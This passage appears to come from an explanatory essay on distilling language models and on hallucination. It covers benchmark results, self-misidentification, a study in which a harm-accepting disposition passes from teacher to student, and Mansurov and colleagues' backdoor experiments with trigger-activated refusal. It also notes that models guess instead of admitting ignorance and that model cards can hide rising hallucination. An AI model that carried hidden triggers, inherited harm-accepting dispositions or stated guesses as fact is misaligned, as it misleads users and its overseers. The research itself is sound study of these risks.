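American companies have widely adopted these models. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees found that startups and large companies alike were choosing Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and good. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). The chairmen are concerned about security and warn that replacing the models later would take years. This dependence also matters for honesty, because a company that adapts a downloaded model starts with whatever habits the model already has. Ordinary fine-tuning can then make the model less likely to admit ignorance, as Shi and colleagues found with Llama.

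### Models that name the wrong maker

Some models give a false answer when asked who made them. After DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, TechCrunch reported that it often identified itself as ChatGPT. An obvious possible cause is that its training data included text written by ChatGPT. A student that learns to say "I am ChatGPT" this way is a very simple case of a model asserting something that only its teacher had grounds to assert.

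In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested for distillation in two ways. They used adversarial prompts to push models into contradicting their official identity, and they measured how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's. Most of the well-known models they tested appeared heavily distilled, except Claude, Gemini and Doubao.

A model calling itself ChatGPT is at best suggestive evidence that it was distilled from ChatGPT. The web has contained many ChatGPT transcripts since late 2022, so a model can pick up the name in pretraining without distillation. Asking a model its name can also miss real distillation, because a developer can delete every sentence about identity from the teacher's text before training on it.

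### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a benchmark of factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It takes points off for wrong answers but not for declining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the hallucination rate as

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

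This rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer to them, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. The benchmark's net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common.

The company tested several large Chinese open models on the original version during 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) covered DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash in April, and Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) added GLM-5.2 in June. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its predecessor K2.6, and Artificial Analysis (2026) tested an updated V4 Flash. The first three columns below give answers per 100 questions. The wrong-answer figures and V4 Pro's accuracy are calculated from the published rates. The last column gives wrong answers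 as a share of all right and wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 25 | 21 | 54 | 28% | 46% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 26 | 41 | 39% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 28 | 26 | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July | 37 | 53 | 10 | 84% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43 | 53 | 3 | 94% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April | 37 | 60 | 3 | 96% | 62% |

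The April V4 Flash is much smaller than V4 Pro and answered fewer questions correctly. It declined to answer just as rarely, so it gave about seven more wrong answers per 100 questions. A small model would behave this way if it had copied a teacher that always answers, or if it had been tuned on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

The July update is more informative because so little else changed. V4 Flash kept its size and its 37% accuracy, but its wrong answers fell from about 60 to 53 per 100 questions because DeepSeek had made it somewhat more willing to decline to answer. A model's readiness to guess can evidently change while its knowledge stays about the same.

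Moonshot's results are more ambiguous. The hallucination rate rose from 39% for K2.6 to 51% for K3, which Artificial Analysis describes as a regression. But per 100 questions, K3 gave 13 more right answers and only one or two more wrong ones. Its rate rose mainly because the denominator is the number of questions without a correct answer, and K3 left far fewer of those.

Which of these models is better depends on how much harm an error does. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so K3 would score about 18 and GLM-5.2 about 4. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and GLM-5.2 would score higher, at about −164 to K3's −202. The comparison is rough because nobody told the models about either threshold.

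The newest figures aren't comparable with these because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it launched version 1.1 in October 2026. This lowered most models' net scores. On that version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

### Long answers with citations

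*HalluHard* tests models in conversations that are closer to professional use. Each conversation opens with one of 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines or programming. A second language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions. Every prompt to the tested model includes an instruction to cite sources for its factual claims.

Outside programming, a judge model splits the answers into individual claims, searches the web for each cited source and reads its full text where necessary. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support what the model attributes to it:

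$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{extracted and verifiable claims}}$$

In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but claimed that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its designers required answers that don't change. An earlier kind of automatic checker that reads only the snippets in search results could easily miss such an error. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of decisions about whether the reference was right and 87.9% of those about its content. That check covered only ten responses, all about research papers, and about 120 claims in total.

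Even the strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.5, hallucinated about 30% of the time with web search and 60% without it. Errors also became more common in later turns, as models built on their own earlier mistakes. These rates are from early 2026 and are weak evidence about models released since.

A model can do well on one of these benchmarks and badly on the other, partly because they use different denominators. *AA-Omniscience* divides wrong answers by all the answers that weren't correct, while *HalluHard* divides unsupported claims by all the claims it could check. The last two columns of the table apply different denominators to the same answers. GLM-5.2 has a much lower error rate than Kimi K3 by the *AA-Omniscience* method, at 28% against 51%, but a higher one when the denominator is answers given, at 46% against 37%.

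The tasks differ as well. A model can decline a short question in one sentence and lose nothing by it. A user who asks for a discussion of protein kinase inhibitors expects several paragraphs, and a model that is cautious about isolated facts may still write them rather than decline. *HalluHard* also penalises a true statement with an invented reference. Remembering which paper reported a finding is harder than remembering the finding, and may be especially hard for a small model.

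### Why the scores don't identify a cause

Hallucination rates differ widely between the accused companies' models, which suggests that learning from a frontier teacher doesn't reliably produce a model that guesses. The agencies accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro had a hallucination rate of 94% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had a rate of 39%. The closed model GPT-5.6 Terra had a rate of 85% on the same version of the benchmark, almost the same as the July V4 Flash.

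These models also differ in size, pretraining data, reward design and instructions about when to decline, and their developers have not published enough detail to separate these influences. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and V4 Flash has 284 billion, far more than the small students in the controlled experiments. A model that large may already have stored many of the facts its teacher states, which would make copying the teacher's answers less harmful.

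The rankings are still useful to someone choosing a model, who needs to know how often it guesses, whatever the reason. Comparisons of a student with its own starting model, such as those in *AbstentionBench*, are much better evidence about distillation.

### Can a student inherit a disposition from correct answers?

Removing false or unfamiliar statements from a teacher's text might not remove everything the teacher passes on. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested this with two versions of Qwen3-32B. Using 22 short scenarios, Tang and Yen trained one version to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and the other to avoid such risks. Both versions then answered science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on those correct answers. The training text contained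 no harmful requests or refusals.

The students then took ManagerBench, a test in which an AI agent must choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table gives the share of cases in which the student avoided the harm. "Filtered" means training ignored the tokens on which the two teachers would have disagreed, about 2% of the text.

| Student | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points |
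|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, filtered | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, filtered | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

The students shifted towards whichever teacher they had copied, even though both sets of answers were correct and unrelated to safety. Granite comes from a different company and model family, so a trait can pass between models that don't share a base model. Transfer through number sequences had seemed to require a shared one.

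A person reading the training text would have been unlikely to spot the difference. The tokens on which the teachers disagreed were often ordinary words such as "how", "hold" and "spread", and the teachers disagreed on them only in some contexts. Ignoring an equal number of random tokens left the gap roughly unchanged, so the disagreements accounted for much of the effect. Having another model paraphrase the answers didn't eliminate the effect.

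Later safety training increased harm avoidance but did not close the gap between students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the original, unmodified one. Tang and Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B students of both teachers preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. Harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 39.3% in students of the harm-accepting teacher and from 45.6% to 52.1% in students of the original. The tendency to accept harm also passed to students through on-policy distillation, without any text from the teachers.

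The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and Granite showed little separation between them. Even in the Qwen experiments, the students' willingness to comply with plainly harmful requests didn't consistently follow the teacher's. The higher harm avoidance also had a drawback, since students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher more often passed up the practical option when no person was at risk.

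Tang and Yen studied harm avoidance rather than honesty, and they didn't measure whether students guessed or abstained. But readiness to answer might be a similarly broad disposition. If it passes from teacher to student in the same way, a builder could remove every unfamiliar fact from the teacher's text and still produce a student that is too willing to answer. Their design could test this directly. Researchers would train one teacher to guess and another to abstain, have both write correct solutions to the same mathematics problems, train a student on each set of solutions, and then ask the students about obscure facts.

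### Rules that apply only sometimes

Narrower behaviour passes much less easily through text. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, a pattern chosen in advance, and to behave normally otherwise. This is called a backdoor. They then trained students on the teachers' responses to 3,000 ordinary questions, with no backdoor examples among them. Their most effective trigger consisted of common words from those questions, such as "name", "difference" and "many", scattered through the prompt. With that trigger present, the students refused this often:

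| Student | Before distillation | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |

The teachers refused 99–100% of the time. Across all four triggers, students trained on text, including number sequences, refused an average of 1.7% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the 2.2% for untrained models. Most results come from single training runs, but the contrast is too large for variation between runs to explain.

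Mansurov and colleagues' explanation is that the rule about when to refuse was largely absent from the sampled text but left traces in the teacher's probabilities.

Admitting ignorance is also a conditional behaviour. A teacher may reliably decline to answer questions about people it has never encountered, but a builder whose prompts cover only people the teacher has information about will collect none of those refusals. The parallel with Mansurov and colleagues' work is inexact, because they planted an artificial rule.

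### Did Chinese censorship pass to an American student?

Yu and colleagues used a teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, that already had the unwanted behaviour of avoiding or softening politically sensitive subjects. When it was asked about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward, its answer attributed the famine to the weather and agricultural mismanagement and gave no death toll. Its answer about the Soviet famine in Ukraine named Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million. The researchers wrote 152 pairs of questions like these, each matching a question sensitive in China with a similar one about another country, and had four judge models score every answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

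These are the results for the 76 pairs on core political subjects:

| Model | China-sensitive questions | Matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B taught by V4 Flash | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B taught by itself | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |

The student improved at financial reasoning and showed no sign of the teacher's censorship. The matched questions are a good control because a model that had become worse at history, or had started avoiding all difficult subjects, would have scored high in both columns.

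CTGT has an interest in this result because it offers the models it trained. The study also covers only training on financial problems, which gave the teacher little reason to censor anything. If the student's training data had included the teacher's answers about Chinese history, the student might well have learned to repeat their omissions. The study therefore supports a claim about narrow training data, but does not show that students in general avoid learning their teachers' evasions.

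It also seems to conflict with *Imprinting*, where a disposition did pass through unrelated problems. The results may differ because the traits affect different amounts of the teacher's ordinary writing. Tang and Yen's changes to their teachers altered word choices even in science answers, whereas censorship of one country's history may leave a calculation of bond yields untouched. If so, students should inherit a confident manner, which is present in nearly every answer, more easily than selective abstention, which appears only on certain questions. No experiment has yet compared how well these two traits transfer in one set of students.

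When gpt-oss-120B received hints about its own mistakes and then trained on its corrected solutions, it did as well on financial reasoning as the version taught by DeepSeek, in every repetition. Builders may therefore not need a larger teacher for some specialised tasks, and a model trained on its own solutions avoids copying claims that depend on another model's knowledge. Builders would still need to check the model's confidence, which can rise when it learns from solutions it wrote with help.

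### What a builder can do with text alone

A builder who has only a closed teacher's text still has full access to the student, so they can still use student-relative filtering and confidence training. They should also check whether the teacher's text contains refusals and, if it doesn't, add some for questions the student can't answer.

Testing afterwards is fairly easy for short questions. Version 1.1 of Artificial Analysis's benchmark has public and private questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets correlated at 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average, so the public questions are a good substitute for the full test, at least until developers start training on them. Checking long answers takes more work. The two human annotators for *HalluHard* needed around ten hours to check ten responses, though its automatic judge costs about a third as much as a commercial search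 agent.

The most informative comparison is between the student and its own starting model. Suppose the starting model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 60. After distillation, it gets 24 right and 66 wrong, and declines 10. In the model card, the document published with a model, the developer could truthfully report that accuracy rose by 4 points without mentioning that the hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that the model got wrong instead of declining, rose from 25% to 87%. DeepSeek's July update is a real example of the opposite, where accuracy alone would have hidden an improvement.

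OpenAI's 2025 model card for its two gpt-oss models includes some of the necessary figures. The 20-billion-parameter model had lower accuracy and a higher hallucination rate than the 120-billion-parameter one on both SimpleQA and PersonQA, a set of questions about people. These figures don't measure calibration.

A fuller model card would report how often the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer, both before and after distillation. It would also include the system prompt used in the test, the calibration error for stated confidence, the teacher's name and the kinds of prompt the teacher answered. Builders who broke a closed model's terms have a reason not to name the teacher, but they could still publish the test results. So could anyone who downloads the model, including a company that has fine-tuned it again and needs new figures for its own version.
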